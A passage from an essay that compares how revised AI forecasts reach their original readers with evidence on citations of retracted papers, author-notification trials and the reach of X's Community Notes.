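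In June 2024, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) revised these dates, giving an 80% chance that developers would fully use the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the central date. It compared this with the earlier forecast, summarised as 2024, which is the fair comparison and gives a delay of about four years. But a reader who remembered "before 2026" from the old abstract and then saw "between 2026 and 2032" in the new one could easily think that the forecast had barely moved. Mismatched figures make this change look smaller than it was, whereas in the newspaper stories about *AI 2027* they made a change look bigger.

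Villalobos and colleagues explained the delay by two research findings. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be as good for training as books and scientific papers, or better, which multiplied their estimate of the high-quality stock by five. Developers could also train a model on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five. The 2022 estimate was about 10 trillion tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word). Multiplying it out gives

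10 × 5 × (2 to 5) = 100 to 250 trillion tokens,

and the new paper's central figure is 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. Thirty times as much text buys only about four more years because datasets grow exponentially. If nothing else in the model had changed, the two dates would imply growth of about 2.3 times a year, since 2.3 to the fourth power is about 28.

The new date also assumes that developers choose the model and dataset sizes that perform best for a given amount of computation. Many prefer smaller models trained on more text, because those are cheaper to run. If developers use five times the best-performing amount of text, the date becomes 2027, and at a hundred times it becomes 2025. Llama 3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, used about ten times the best-performing amount.

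Because of versioning, the original address of *Will we run out of data?* (2022) now shows the paper's new title, new dates and an abstract from 2024. The paper is still listed under 2022 because its address is the same.

Copies on other sites kept the old version. An HTML copy of *Will we run out of data?* on a site that converts papers into web pages still has the 2022 text, in which language data runs out between 2030 and 2050. In March 2026, the paper's listing on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, still had the old title and the "before 2026" abstract. An AI-generated summary above the abstract had the same forecast date.

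In September 2026 Epoch's own site also still carried the 2022 article, with its original dates and no notice of the revision. The authors' biographies at the foot of the page were current, and mentioned that one author had since left to run another company. The site presumably updates biographies automatically, whereas somebody would have to add a notice by hand. Adding one would have taken a few minutes. Its absence for more than two years was probably an oversight, since Epoch had explained the change openly on the newer page.

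As a result, two 2026 papers cite the work under its new title but with different years. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, from June, gives 2024, and *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, from October, gives 2022. Somebody who looks up the second citation will find the dates 2026 to 2032 and may think that Epoch forecast them in 2022, before anyone had published the findings behind them. That reader would not learn that there was an older forecast.

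The old date was still in use in March 2025, nine months after the revision. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Empowered IoT for 6G Networks*, wrote that high-quality public datasets "may be exhausted by 2026". The wording closely matches the 2022 abstract, though that doesn't prove the abstract was their source. They were arguing for linking language models to household and industrial devices, which produce large amounts of private data, so an early shortage of public text helped their case. In the same month, *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cited the new paper as published at a major conference. Its reference list also has a 2022 entry from Epoch's blog by the same six authors.

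### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In May 2025 he told the New York Times by email that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

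Hinton was mostly correcting his own error, and he didn't blame others for misquoting him. He narrowed a claim he had made too broadly and conceded that he was wrong about a date that had already passed. The correction came almost nine years after the remark and about four years after the five-year deadline. In the United States, a doctor normally needs five years of training after medical school to become a radiologist, so someone choosing a specialty in 2016 had to decide, train and qualify before Hinton revised his forecast. Cotra and Epoch revised their forecasts while people could still act on the new dates.

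The recording of the 2016 talk has not been changed, and the speaker can't annotate it himself. Whoever hosts it could add a line to the description, but people mostly encounter the remark as a short clip or a quotation, so they wouldn't see it. The newspaper probably told far more people about the change than had been in the room in Toronto, but nobody seems to know how many of its readers were doctors or students who had taken the original advice seriously.

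### Patel's return to the same channel

In his first forecast, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued on June 2 that AI systems were hard to use as workers because they couldn't keep learning from experience, as a new employee does. He gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job by 2032. In December he described himself in a subtitle as "moderately bearish in the short term".

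On November 13, 2026, Patel publicly revised his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had watched AI solve hundreds of hard mathematical problems whose answers a computer or a colleague can check. He concluded that AI research consists largely of similarly checkable problems, because a company can test whether a change makes training more efficient.

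The two essays forecast different things. The 2032 date was for AI that learns on the job, and the 2030 date is for AI as good as the best human experts at everything. Comparing the dates makes a very large change of mind look like a two-year shift. Patel's first two paragraphs prevent this by giving his old and new answers to the same question. He did not withdraw the older argument, and in a follow-up video, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that lacking the ability to learn makes AI less productive at ordinary jobs. A reader should keep that part of the 2025 essay and change the date.

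Dwarkesh Patel published the essay on the same site as before and narrated it on YouTube, Spotify and Apple Podcasts. The follow-up came eleven days later. This is close to a reissued headline, but the headline is about mathematics, and the forecast is in the subtitle, "Why I now expect superintelligence by 2030". On November 18, Mowshowitz (2026) put the forecast in a section heading of *Quickly, There's No Time*, "Dwarkesh Patel Now Expects Superintelligence by 2030".

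Subscribers who had received the old essay would have received the new one too, unless they had unsubscribed. But another newsletter had passed Patel's June 2025 essay to its own subscribers with a recommendation, and they would hear of the new forecast only if that newsletter passed it on as well. Copies can also arrive late. Grilo (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, reposted the December essay on the Effective Altruism Forum two months after it appeared, though with the original date in the title.

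In March 2026 the June 2025 essay topped a list of pieces on the site's home page, with 1,454 likes. The November 2026 essay had 126 when it was at most three weeks old. The two counts can't fairly be compared, because the June essay had had nine months to collect likes, and they leave out YouTube. But new visitors had been seeing the sceptical June essay first for some time. Patel did tell readers in its opening lines on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site that these were his thoughts "as of June 2025", so anyone who reads that far knows to check for something newer. Cotra's post and Epoch's old page lack this protection.

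### What a few cases can establish

| Forecast | Change | Route | What was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, transformative AI | about 2050 to about 2040 (medians) | New forum post | Linked on a second forum within a day; no note in the original text in March 2025 |
| Epoch AI, text for training | 2024 to 2028 (central dates) | New version at the same address | Right dates at the address; old dates on copies and on Epoch's own 2022 page |
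| Hinton, radiologists | "Within five years" to wrong on timing, and about images only | Newspaper interview | Came after the deadline; the recording can't show the change |
| Patel, superintelligence | "Better part of a decade" to 2030 | New essay on the same channel | Mowshowitz repeated the new date in five days; the old essay had been prominent on the site |

A single case is enough to show that a research group can revise a forecast carefully, explain why, and still leave the old dates on its own website for two years, or that a reader can post a new date on another forum overnight. Four cases are too few to estimate how often either happens.

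Four cases are too few to show how often revised AI forecasts fail to reach their original readers. Even if these four had been drawn at random and all had failed, failure could be the rule or could happen only about half the time, since a 47% failure rate would produce four failures out of four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The four also weren't drawn at random. They are well-known forecasts by people who publish their changes of mind, while a forecaster who quietly stops mentioning an old date leaves no revision to find.

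The later quotations are also only examples, and they can't show how common the old date is if they were found by searching for it. For Epoch's forecast, a researcher could estimate a rate by collecting every paper that cited it after June 2024 and reporting the share that used each date. This would not reveal why an author used the old date, or whether an author who used 2028 had ever believed the 2024 date. Researchers have made similar counts for retracted papers, where the notice has a date and databases record the later citations.

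## Citations of retracted papers

PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, labels retracted papers, which lets researchers study how long people go on using withdrawn findings. Some read the sentences in which later papers cite a retracted one and count how many mention the retraction. Others compare how often retracted papers and similar unretracted papers are cited. The largest comparisons find that retraction cuts citations by more than half, but more than nine in ten of the remaining citations don't mention the retraction.

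### Reading the citing sentences

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, found 169,434 citations of the 7,813 papers that PubMed listed as retracted in August 2020. Citation records don't include the citing text, so they searched a collection of about two million open-access biomedical articles and found 48,134 passages that cite a retracted paper, most of them single sentences.

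A post-retraction citation is one in work published after the retraction. But a paper published a month after a retraction notice was probably written before it, since medical journals often take four to seven months from submission to publication. Hsiao and Schneider therefore counted only citations from the calendar year after the retraction onwards, which left 13,252 passages. They searched by computer for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr" near the citation, and for reference lists that included the retraction notice. They then checked every hit by hand, because biomedical papers also discuss withdrawal symptoms. If a paper mentioned the retraction once, they counted all its passages about the retracted work as mentioning it. Even under that generous rule, only 722 passages (5.4%) counted.

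Other researchers get similar figures. Cor and Sood (2022) examined more than 3,000 retracted articles and found that about 91% of post-retraction citations noted no concern. Of the 18 earlier studies that Hsiao and Schneider tabulate, about two-thirds found that fewer than 8% of citations mentioned the retraction. The high figures come mostly from notorious papers. Perhaps the best-known retracted paper in medicine is Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which The Lancet partly retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010. The share of its citations that mentioned a retraction was 38% from 2005 to 2010 and 72% from 2011 to 2018.

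Authors seem to cite retracted papers for much the same purposes as before the retraction. Introductions contained 24% of citing passages before retraction and 30% after it, while the share in methods sections fell from 7% to 5%. Most of these citations are background, in sentences that list earlier work on a topic. Even among the 722 passages that mentioned the retraction, 453 cited the paper as related work. Another 62 used it as an example of bad science, and 35 explained why a review had left it out. A post-retraction citation isn't necessarily a mistake, since a historian of the vaccine scare has to cite Wakefield, but it is a problem when the citation doesn't mention the retraction.

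But the 5.4% leaves out everyone who saw the notice and dropped the paper, because those people wrote no passage to count.

### Counting against a control group

Citations of a typical paper rise for a few years after publication and then decline. If a journal retracts a paper near its peak, citations will fall even if nobody reads the notice, and if it retracts the paper in its first year, they may rise even if many people do. So researchers need to estimate how often the paper would have been cited without the retraction, usually by looking at similar unretracted papers.

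Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with a similar number of unretracted ones, picked at random from the same journals and years. Before the retraction, the retracted papers received 4.85 citations a year on average and the controls 3.88. Afterwards the retracted papers received 1.93 and the controls 4.73. The controls' citations had grown by a factor of 4.73 / 3.88, or about 1.22. At the same rate of growth, the retracted papers would have received

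4.85 × 1.22 ≈ 5.9

citations a year. They received about a third of that, which is a fall of 67%. (Kühberger and colleagues say about 60%, which doesn't allow for the retracted papers' early lead. They suspect the lead is no accident, since somebody has to take an interest in a paper before they find out what is wrong with it.)

Ten years earlier, Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing knowledge in the scientific community*, had described the decline in citations as "immediate, severe, and long-lived". They compared each of 677 biomedical papers retracted between 1972 and 2006 with the papers published just before and after it. Annual citations fell by 65% relative to these neighbours, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), a blog about academic publishing. The fall was 50% in the first year and 72% by the tenth.

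These results are compatible with Hsiao and Schneider's. If a paper would have received 100 more citations without a retraction, a 65% fall leaves 35. If 5.4% of those mention the retraction, that is about two, so 33 still treat the paper as sound. Retraction can therefore stop about two-thirds of bad citations even though almost all the remaining citations ignore it. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different sets of papers. Some citations may also have disappeared without the citing author ever seeing a notice, because a search tool ranked the paper lower or a colleague advised against it.

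A search for old AI forecasts still in circulation has the same bias, because it misses journalists who learned of the new date and quietly stopped citing the old one.

### A case where the notices did nothing

In 2026 Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland released a preprint that found retractions and other notices had almost no effect on citation rates. They had been investigating the nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi for years, and in 2019 they had sent journals detailed concerns about 172 papers on clinical trials. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* reports that journals retracted 23 of the papers and attached an expression of concern, which warns of serious doubts without withdrawing the paper, to 38. The journals put some other notice on 41 and did nothing about 70.

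This is close to a natural experiment on how the strength of a warning affects citations. Citations of both flagged and unflagged papers rose steadily, peaked between 45 and 65 months after publication and then declined at similar rates. There was little evidence that any kind of notice had a meaningful effect on citations.

They told Retraction Watch that the result should generalise because the trials had appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. Jodi Schneider, co-author of the 2022 study, was less convinced, and her doubt seems right. The papers share an author, a field and a history, and 23 retracted papers are too few to rule out a modest effect. But a fall of 65% should be visible even in a set that small, so the result still needs explaining.

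### Why the answers differ

| Study | Retracted papers | Typical delay before the notice | Compared with | Change in citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues | 677 | under 2 years (mean) | papers next to them in print | 65% lower |
| Kühberger and colleagues | over 3,000 | 2 years (median) | random papers, same journal and year | about 60% lower |
| Studd, Avenell, Grey and Bolland | 23 | 5 years (mean, all notices) | 70 unflagged trials by the same author | little or none |

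Delay is probably the most important difference. Asemi's papers got their notices an average of five years after publication, by which time, the authors told Retraction Watch, the trials were probably embedded in the literature and in databases. Kühberger and colleagues compared papers retracted within two years with papers retracted later. After the same correction for the controls' growth, citations were about 72% below the expected level for the early group and about 62% below it for the late group. The gap is real but small, and neither group's citations came close to zero.

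*Assessing the impact of retraction* fills in some of the distance. It covers clinical trials, whose median time to retraction was five and a half years. Its authors took 218 retracted trials, fitted a trend to their monthly citations over the two years before retraction, and measured how far the next two years departed from it. Citations dropped by 22.9% at once and by a further 1.9% each month. After a year they were

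1 − 0.771 × 0.981¹² ≈ 39%

below the trend. (The authors give 45.7%, which is the sum of the monthly percentages, but monthly falls compound.)

Two anaesthetists, Yoshitaka Fujii and Joachim Boldt, wrote 154 of those 218 papers, and newspapers covered both frauds widely. Citations of their papers immediately fell by about 48%. The other 64 papers had no significant immediate drop, only a slow decline of 1.8% a month, or about 20% after one year and 35% after two. So a late retraction without much publicity has a small, gradual effect, and Asemi's papers look less like an outlier.

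Citations naturally decline as papers age, which accounts for more of the disagreement. Asemi's notices came at about 60 months, when citations were peaking anyway. Without the 70 unflagged papers for comparison, a researcher would have seen citations fall after the notices and concluded that they worked. Early retraction produces the opposite mistake, making it look as if retraction failed to reduce citations. In Kühberger's early group, citations rose from 0.62 a year before retraction to 1.53 after it, although controls had reached 5.09.

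Several alarming figures on citations of retracted papers are weak evidence that retractions fail, because they have no control group. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that 30% of the retracted articles with any citations had more citations after retraction than before, and that the later citations kept accumulating. But a running total can't go down, and a young paper will often gain citations even after an effective retraction. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports that 462 of 515 retracted papers were cited after retraction, but that count includes papers with only one later citation. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* finds that 51.1% of retracted AI articles had a field citation ratio above 1, meaning more citations than the average paper of the same age and field, and treats this as evidence of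 continued influence. But the ratio includes citations from before the retraction, so a paper could score well above 1 without being cited since.

Readers of The Scholarly Kitchen asked why Neale and colleagues had found no difference in citations between retracted papers and controls in a very similar set. Furman replied that Neale had compared total citations after retraction, whereas his own team had compared each paper's citation rate before and after. Retracted papers start with more citations than the controls, so their citations can fall a lot and still match those of the controls.

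Studd and colleagues' controls have a different weakness, since they are by the same author as the retracted papers, and a retraction can damage an author's other work. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, found that citations of an author's earlier papers fell by 6.9% a year relative to controls. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2015) found a lasting 5% to 10% fall in citations of related papers, including other people's. If the scandal also reduced citations of Asemi's unflagged papers, the comparison would understate the effect of the notices. But spillovers of this size are much too small to hide a 65% fall.

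Together, the studies suggest that a retraction within a couple of years of publication prevents most of the citations a paper would otherwise have received, while a late retraction without publicity prevents few.

### Who keeps citing

Woo and Walsh, in *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, studied 2,123 retracted articles and found that between 38% and 44% of their citations came after the retraction. They used a language model to measure how far each citing paper's subject was from that of the retracted paper. Citations made after retraction came disproportionately from distant fields, and this pattern was much stronger for retracted papers in high-status journals.

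Woo and Walsh contrast reading a paper thoroughly before citing it with relying on cues, such as that the paper exists, is on the right topic and appeared in a good journal. Someone in the field will know the work and may have heard that it was discredited. An outsider has only the cues, and a prestigious journal's name still looks reassuring after the retraction. Papers may draw more distant readers as they age, retracted or not, so citations from other fields don't by themselves prove that outsiders missed the notice. Woo and Walsh doubt that more visible labels would help much, since people who rely on cues may not look at the paper at all.

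The 6G paper that still gave the old date for running out of training data fits this account, since it was written by people outside the small group who follow AI timelines and would have heard about Epoch AI's revision.

Other authors never come across the label because they use a copy. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, read 238 papers citing retracted articles whose publisher displayed a clear notice, and found that the vast majority cited them positively. Phil Davis, who wrote the Scholarly Kitchen post, had searched for retracted papers elsewhere and found many of them on laboratory websites, in university repositories and in researchers' personal reference libraries. He noted that people have little incentive to check a paper's status again once they have downloaded it. Even databases vary. In one sample of 150 retracted papers that Hsiao and Schneider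 describe, PubMed labelled all of them and CINAHL, a nursing database, labelled none. (The RetractoBot trial, which emailed authors who had cited retracted papers, tests what happens when the notice goes to them instead.)

News and social media can reach people who aren't looking for a retraction notice, but this attention doesn't necessarily reduce citations. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) finds that papers with more attention are retracted sooner but receive more citations after the retraction. It suggests that coverage makes the paper more visible, and that some of the extra citations criticise it. Yet the heavily publicised Fujii and Boldt retractions had the largest immediate fall in citations. The results may differ because coverage of a paper's claim makes the paper better known, while coverage of the fraud warns people off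 it, and a general measure of attention combines the two. Neither study separates them, so this is a guess.

Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022) describes an analysis of papers that journals later retracted. These papers had often circulated widely in the news and on social media, but interest had typically died away before the retraction. Twitter users had often criticised them before the journals did.

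### From retracted trials into medical guidelines

Some authors use data from retracted papers in their own analyses. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, and a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate, so a retracted trial can change the number that doctors rely on. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, counted 82,398 citations of 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that included the trials' data in meta-analyses.

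Researchers extracted the data behind 3,902 meta-analyses that included retracted trials, reproduced each original result, and ran the analysis again without those trials. The estimated effect changed direction in 8.4% of cases, from benefit to harm or the reverse, and statistical significance changed in 16.0%. The odds of a change of direction were about 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses of ten studies as in those of twenty or more. In 68 reviews the retracted trials had substantially distorted a conclusion, and 157 clinical guideline documents used evidence from those reviews.

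Many of the reviewers may have done nothing wrong, since a trial can look sound for years before a journal retracts it. The failure was mostly in the follow-up. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that reviewers corrected only 5% of affected reviews after the retraction. In a case study that Hsiao and Schneider summarise, researchers followed one retracted paper through two generations of citations and found 23 papers that used its information without citing it, having picked it up from another source. A search for citations of the retracted paper would miss all 23.

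A policy paper that relies on a forecaster's 2027 date creates the same problem as a paper that cites a retracted study. Its readers have no reason to visit the forecaster's website, and a correction there won't change the policy paper.

### The ChatGPT meta-analysis

On May 6, 2025, the journal *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* published a meta-analysis by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University. The paper combined 51 studies of ChatGPT in education, published between November 2022 and February 2025, and reported large or moderate benefits for students' performance, perception of learning and higher-order thinking. The journal retracted it on April 22, 2026.

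The notice, which the National Education Policy Center quotes, attributes the retraction to "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermine the editor's confidence in its conclusions. It adds that the authors hadn't responded. Readers should stop relying on the combined estimate, but the notice doesn't show that ChatGPT fails to help students, and it doesn't discredit the 51 underlying studies.

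According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Integrity Breach*, by the time of the retraction the paper had about half a million readers and 504 citations, 262 of them in journals from its own publisher, Springer Nature. That is roughly ten citations a week. In July, Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) put the citation count at over 500. Neither figure separates citations made before the notice from those made after it. Under Hsiao and Schneider's rule, no citation will count as post-retraction until January 2027, because authors may have finished their 2026 papers before April.

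The earlier studies allow a rough forecast. If the meta-analysis would otherwise have kept getting ten citations a week and the retraction cuts that rate by 65%, about 180 papers will cite it in a typical year, and perhaps ten of them will mention the retraction. The retraction came quickly and got some press, which should lower the first number and raise the second. However, the citation rate of a one-year-old paper in a fast-growing field would normally be rising, so ten a week may be too low.

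Few people seem to have learned of the retraction from the journal itself. Ben Williamson, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, posted the news on Bluesky and LinkedIn, and American reporters then asked him for comment, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026). The flyingpenguin post describes the attention before Williamson's post as minimal. 404 Media's *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* wrongly attributed the paper to *Nature*, a far more prestigious journal with the same publisher, so a reader who checked there would not have found it. Government Technology's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* attributed the retraction to the "Nature Portfolio group of journals", which is closer to correct.

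### Forecasts have no retraction notice

When a paper is retracted, the journal issues a dated notice, PubMed labels the paper, Retraction Watch lists it in a public database, and some reference managers alert their users. Forecasters who change a date have no equivalent system. No registry lists superseded forecasts, and a citation database will show *AI 2027* as an ordinary document indefinitely. If retracted papers keep a third of their expected citations even though these systems work fairly quickly, it would be surprising if superseded forecasts kept a smaller share without them.

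In some respects, though, forecasts compare well with retracted papers. A retraction usually offers no replacement for the finding it removes, so an author who needs to support a sentence may be tempted to keep the old citation, whereas an updated forecast supplies a new number to cite. Many citations of an old forecast are also proper. Someone who cites *AI 2027* for the date of AGI has a duty to list its authors' later medians, but someone who cites it as an influential scenario does not. The 5.4% figure therefore has no direct equivalent for forecasts, and anyone who counted citations of an old forecast would have to read each one to see why it was cited.

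Forecasters also correct themselves much faster than journals do. The AI Futures Project published new medians within months, while a typical retraction takes two to five years. But how much a delay matters depends on how long people keep paying attention. Citations of Asemi's trials peaked after four or five years, whereas the mass audience for *AI 2027* arrived within weeks, so a correction eight months later was very late.

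Forecasters may also worry that a correction will hurt them, as Ajeya Cotra did when she suspected herself of updating too slowly. The citation record is mildly encouraging. Lu and colleagues found that authors who reported the error themselves did not lose citations to their earlier work. Perhaps readers reward honesty, or perhaps authors who come forward tend to have made innocent mistakes. Azoulay and colleagues found that citations fell more after fraud than after honest error, which fits either explanation.

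A larger difficulty is that citation studies don't track the original audience. They count everyone who cites a paper after its retraction, and many of those people may never have seen it before. The 65% fall could come mostly from newcomers who look the paper up, see the label and choose something else, while people who saved a copy years ago keep citing it. Or specialists may hear the news from colleagues while outsiders miss it, as Woo and Walsh's results suggest. A total count can't distinguish these cases, and the difference matters a great deal to a forecaster who wants to reach the people who saw the first date.

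Most of those people will never cite anything. The ChatGPT meta-analysis had about one citation for every thousand readers, even though it was an academic paper. The teachers, parents and officials among the rest may have changed a lesson plan or a budget because of it, and citation databases can't record whether they ever heard about the retraction.

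## Trials and platform data on delivery

Citation counts don't show whether an author missed a retraction or knew about it and cited the paper anyway. Researchers can get closer to telling these cases apart by sending a notice to some people and not others, or by using a social media platform's records of when a notice appeared and what users did next. They have done this for retracted papers and misleading posts, but apparently not yet for a revised forecast.

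### A quarter of a million emails

RetractoBot, a program from the University of Oxford, emails researchers who have cited a retracted paper. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre describe a randomised trial of it in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*. They randomly assigned retracted PubMed articles published since 2000 to two groups, the first with 7,958 articles and the second with 7,963. Between January 8 and February 7, 2024, the program delivered 246,749 emails to authors who had cited articles in the first group, about 31 per article. It sent none about the second group.

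The researchers waited another three months for papers already in press to come out, then counted new citations of both groups from May 8, 2024, to May 7, 2025. Retracted papers differ in age, fame and reason for retraction, which was the main difficulty with the citation studies in the previous section, but random assignment should spread those differences evenly over two groups of nearly 8,000.

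The difference in citation rate was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to 0.041. Taken as citations per article over the year, that is less than one citation avoided for every hundred articles. At the favourable end of the interval, the emails prevented 5.5 citations per hundred articles. The retracted papers that Kühberger and colleagues followed received 1.93 citations a year each, or 193 per hundred, so even this best case would be a fall of about 3%. (The trial's statistical model works on a logarithmic scale. If the reported figures are on that scale too, the best case is a fall of about 5%.)

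Each email asked whether the recipient had already known about the retractions, and 12,631 of the 15,667 people who answered (80.6%) had not. Only about 6% of the emails got an answer, and people surprised by the news may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. Few recipients seem to have resented the message, and 278 of the 482 who wrote back with substantive comments were positive about the project.

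Thousands of authors learned that they had cited a retracted paper, and citations of those papers didn't measurably fall. DeVito and colleagues suggest that reference managers, the programs in which researchers store their sources, may already be having an effect, since more and more of them warn users about retractions. If so, the software warned some authors in both groups anyway. That is compatible with four in five respondents being unaware, because the survey covered papers they had cited in the past, and the software would warn them when they next went to use one.

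The other explanations are inferences from the trial's design. The most likely one is that past citers are mostly not the next citers.

The trial counted everybody's new citations, but only people who had already cited a paper got an email about it. As an invented example, suppose past citers write 10% of a retracted paper's new citations, and 40% of them read the email and remember it when they next write. Even if all of those people drop the paper, its new citations fall by only 4%, which is about the smallest drop the trial could detect. Woo and Walsh found that later citations come disproportionately from distant fields, which also suggests that the emails missed many of the people who would go on to cite the paper.

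Timing may also have hidden part of an effect. Medical papers take months to appear, so many of those published in the summer of 2024 had been submitted before the emails arrived. The researchers plan to repeat the analysis after a longer follow-up. They also randomised articles rather than people, so an author who had cited papers from both groups could get an email about one and start checking all the others, which would lower citations in both groups.

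Judging by this trial, emailing everyone who has cited an old date probably won't keep it out of later papers. But the trial didn't track what the recipients themselves went on to cite, so it doesn't show whether the email corrected the original audience.

### Eighty-six reviews and guidelines

Three of the researchers who studied Zatollah Asemi's papers had earlier run a smaller trial that followed individual publications. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues started from 27 retracted clinical trials in osteoporosis and neurology, all by one research group, and found 88 systematic reviews and clinical guidelines that cited these trials as evidence without acknowledging the retractions. Two researchers, working independently, judged that removing the retracted trials would probably change the findings of 45 of these publications,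 39 of them substantially.

Two of the 88 publications had corrections before any emails went out. In the autumn of 2020 the team emailed about the other 86, up to three times if nobody answered. They randomised the recipients. The emails went either to the contact author alone or to as many as three authors, and in half the cases the team also copied the journal's editor.

Messages about 44 of the 86 publications (51%) received a reply. Writing to three authors brought a reply in 26 of 42 cases (62%), against 16 of 40 (40%) for the contact author alone. Including the editor made almost no difference, with 23 replies out of 44 against 21 out of 44 without the editor. A year later, only nine publications had corrections. Neither extra recipients nor the seriousness of the problem increased that number.

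Every publication in the trial got at least one email, so there was no control group to show how many of the nine corrections would have happened anyway. The emails therefore prompted at most nine corrections.

At least half of these messages got a reply, so somebody had noticed them, and most of the loss came at later steps of the six. Replying takes a few minutes, whereas correcting a systematic review means rerunning the analysis and persuading a journal to publish the result, for little credit. Avenell and colleagues concluded that email alerts are inadequate and that journals should mark affected publications until their authors resolve the concerns. Marking them would at least warn readers before the authors act.

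A forecaster who asks journalists and policy writers to fix an old date is making a similar but usually smaller request. The AI Futures Project had little success with newspapers' general contact addresses. The trial gives a modest reason to write to several named people instead, though the comparison involved only 82 publications.

### How Community Notes works

Social media companies can attach a correction to the original post and to every copy made with the share button, which an email campaign can't do. The largest such system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. It began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, reached all American users in October 2022, and went worldwide that December.

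Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. Until enough raters approve a note, ordinary users can't see it. A simple majority isn't enough, because a large group with one political outlook could then publish whatever it liked. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula X uses to predict the rating that a person u will give a note n:

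rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating across all notes, and i_u is how generous this rater usually is. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of outlook that the software works out from past ratings. If both are at the same end of the scale, the product of the f terms is positive and the formula predicts a good rating, so praise for a note from raters who share its outlook counts for little. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that outlook and generosity don't explain. X publishes a note when i_n reaches 0.40 and the note passes some other checks.

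The formula is cautious about notes with few ratings. It treats each one roughly as if it had started with nine ratings of zero. If a note has k ratings, and r is the average amount by which they exceed what the rest of the formula predicts, then

i_n ≈ r × k / (k + 9).

A note with r = 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach the 0.40 bar, and one with r = 0.5 needs 36. Laprevotte found that a third of 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other main check would reach it if they kept getting similar ratings. Of the older notes in this position, 44% got no more ratings from established raters after their first day.

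As a result, X shows few notes and shows them late:

| Source | Period | Share of notes shown | Delay after the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | to December 2023 | 11.3% | 14.3 hours (median) |
| Chuai and colleagues | October 2022 to June 2024 | 10.1% | 18.1 hours (median) |
| Laprevotte | 2026 | 9% | 26 hours (mean) |

The last delay is a mean and the others are medians, so the table doesn't prove that notes have become slower. In Chuai and colleagues' data, a few notes that took days raised the mean to 61.4 hours. *The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, also gives a median of more than 15 hours. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the delay for about 30,000 health notes. The first note typically appeared 10.4 hours after the post, and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict on it. They never reached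 a verdict on 87.9% of the notes.

Since 2025, AI accounts have also written notes, and the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 such accounts. They can shorten the time before a note is written, but their notes still need ratings from the same human raters.

### Reposts before and after a note

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, paired each post that had a visible note with a similar post that didn't, and compared how quickly users reposted the two before and after the note appeared. The pairs' repost rates had moved in parallel beforehand. Afterwards, the posts with notes received 38.6% fewer reposts in the first hour than they otherwise would have, and 68.2% fewer in the twelfth. The average reduction was 62.0%. In the final version, published in *Nature Communications*,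 it was 61.2%, according to the University of Giessen.

Comparing posts with and without visible notes has a weakness, because a post may lack a note if raters thought it was accurate, and accurate posts may spread differently. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément dealt with this in *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts* (2024) by comparing notes that had just passed X's threshold with notes that had just missed it. This left only 575 posts with visible notes and 711 without, but the two sets should be much alike. Reposts fell by 49% when a note was visible.

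The only randomised estimate, from an internal Twitter test during the 2021 pilot, is lower. Renault and colleagues report that the test found 25% to 34% fewer reposts. But the notes may have been less effective then, since Chuai and colleagues estimated a reduction of 24.5% in the first month after the American launch and about 70% by the twenty-first month. A reduction of about half is a fair summary for more recent years.

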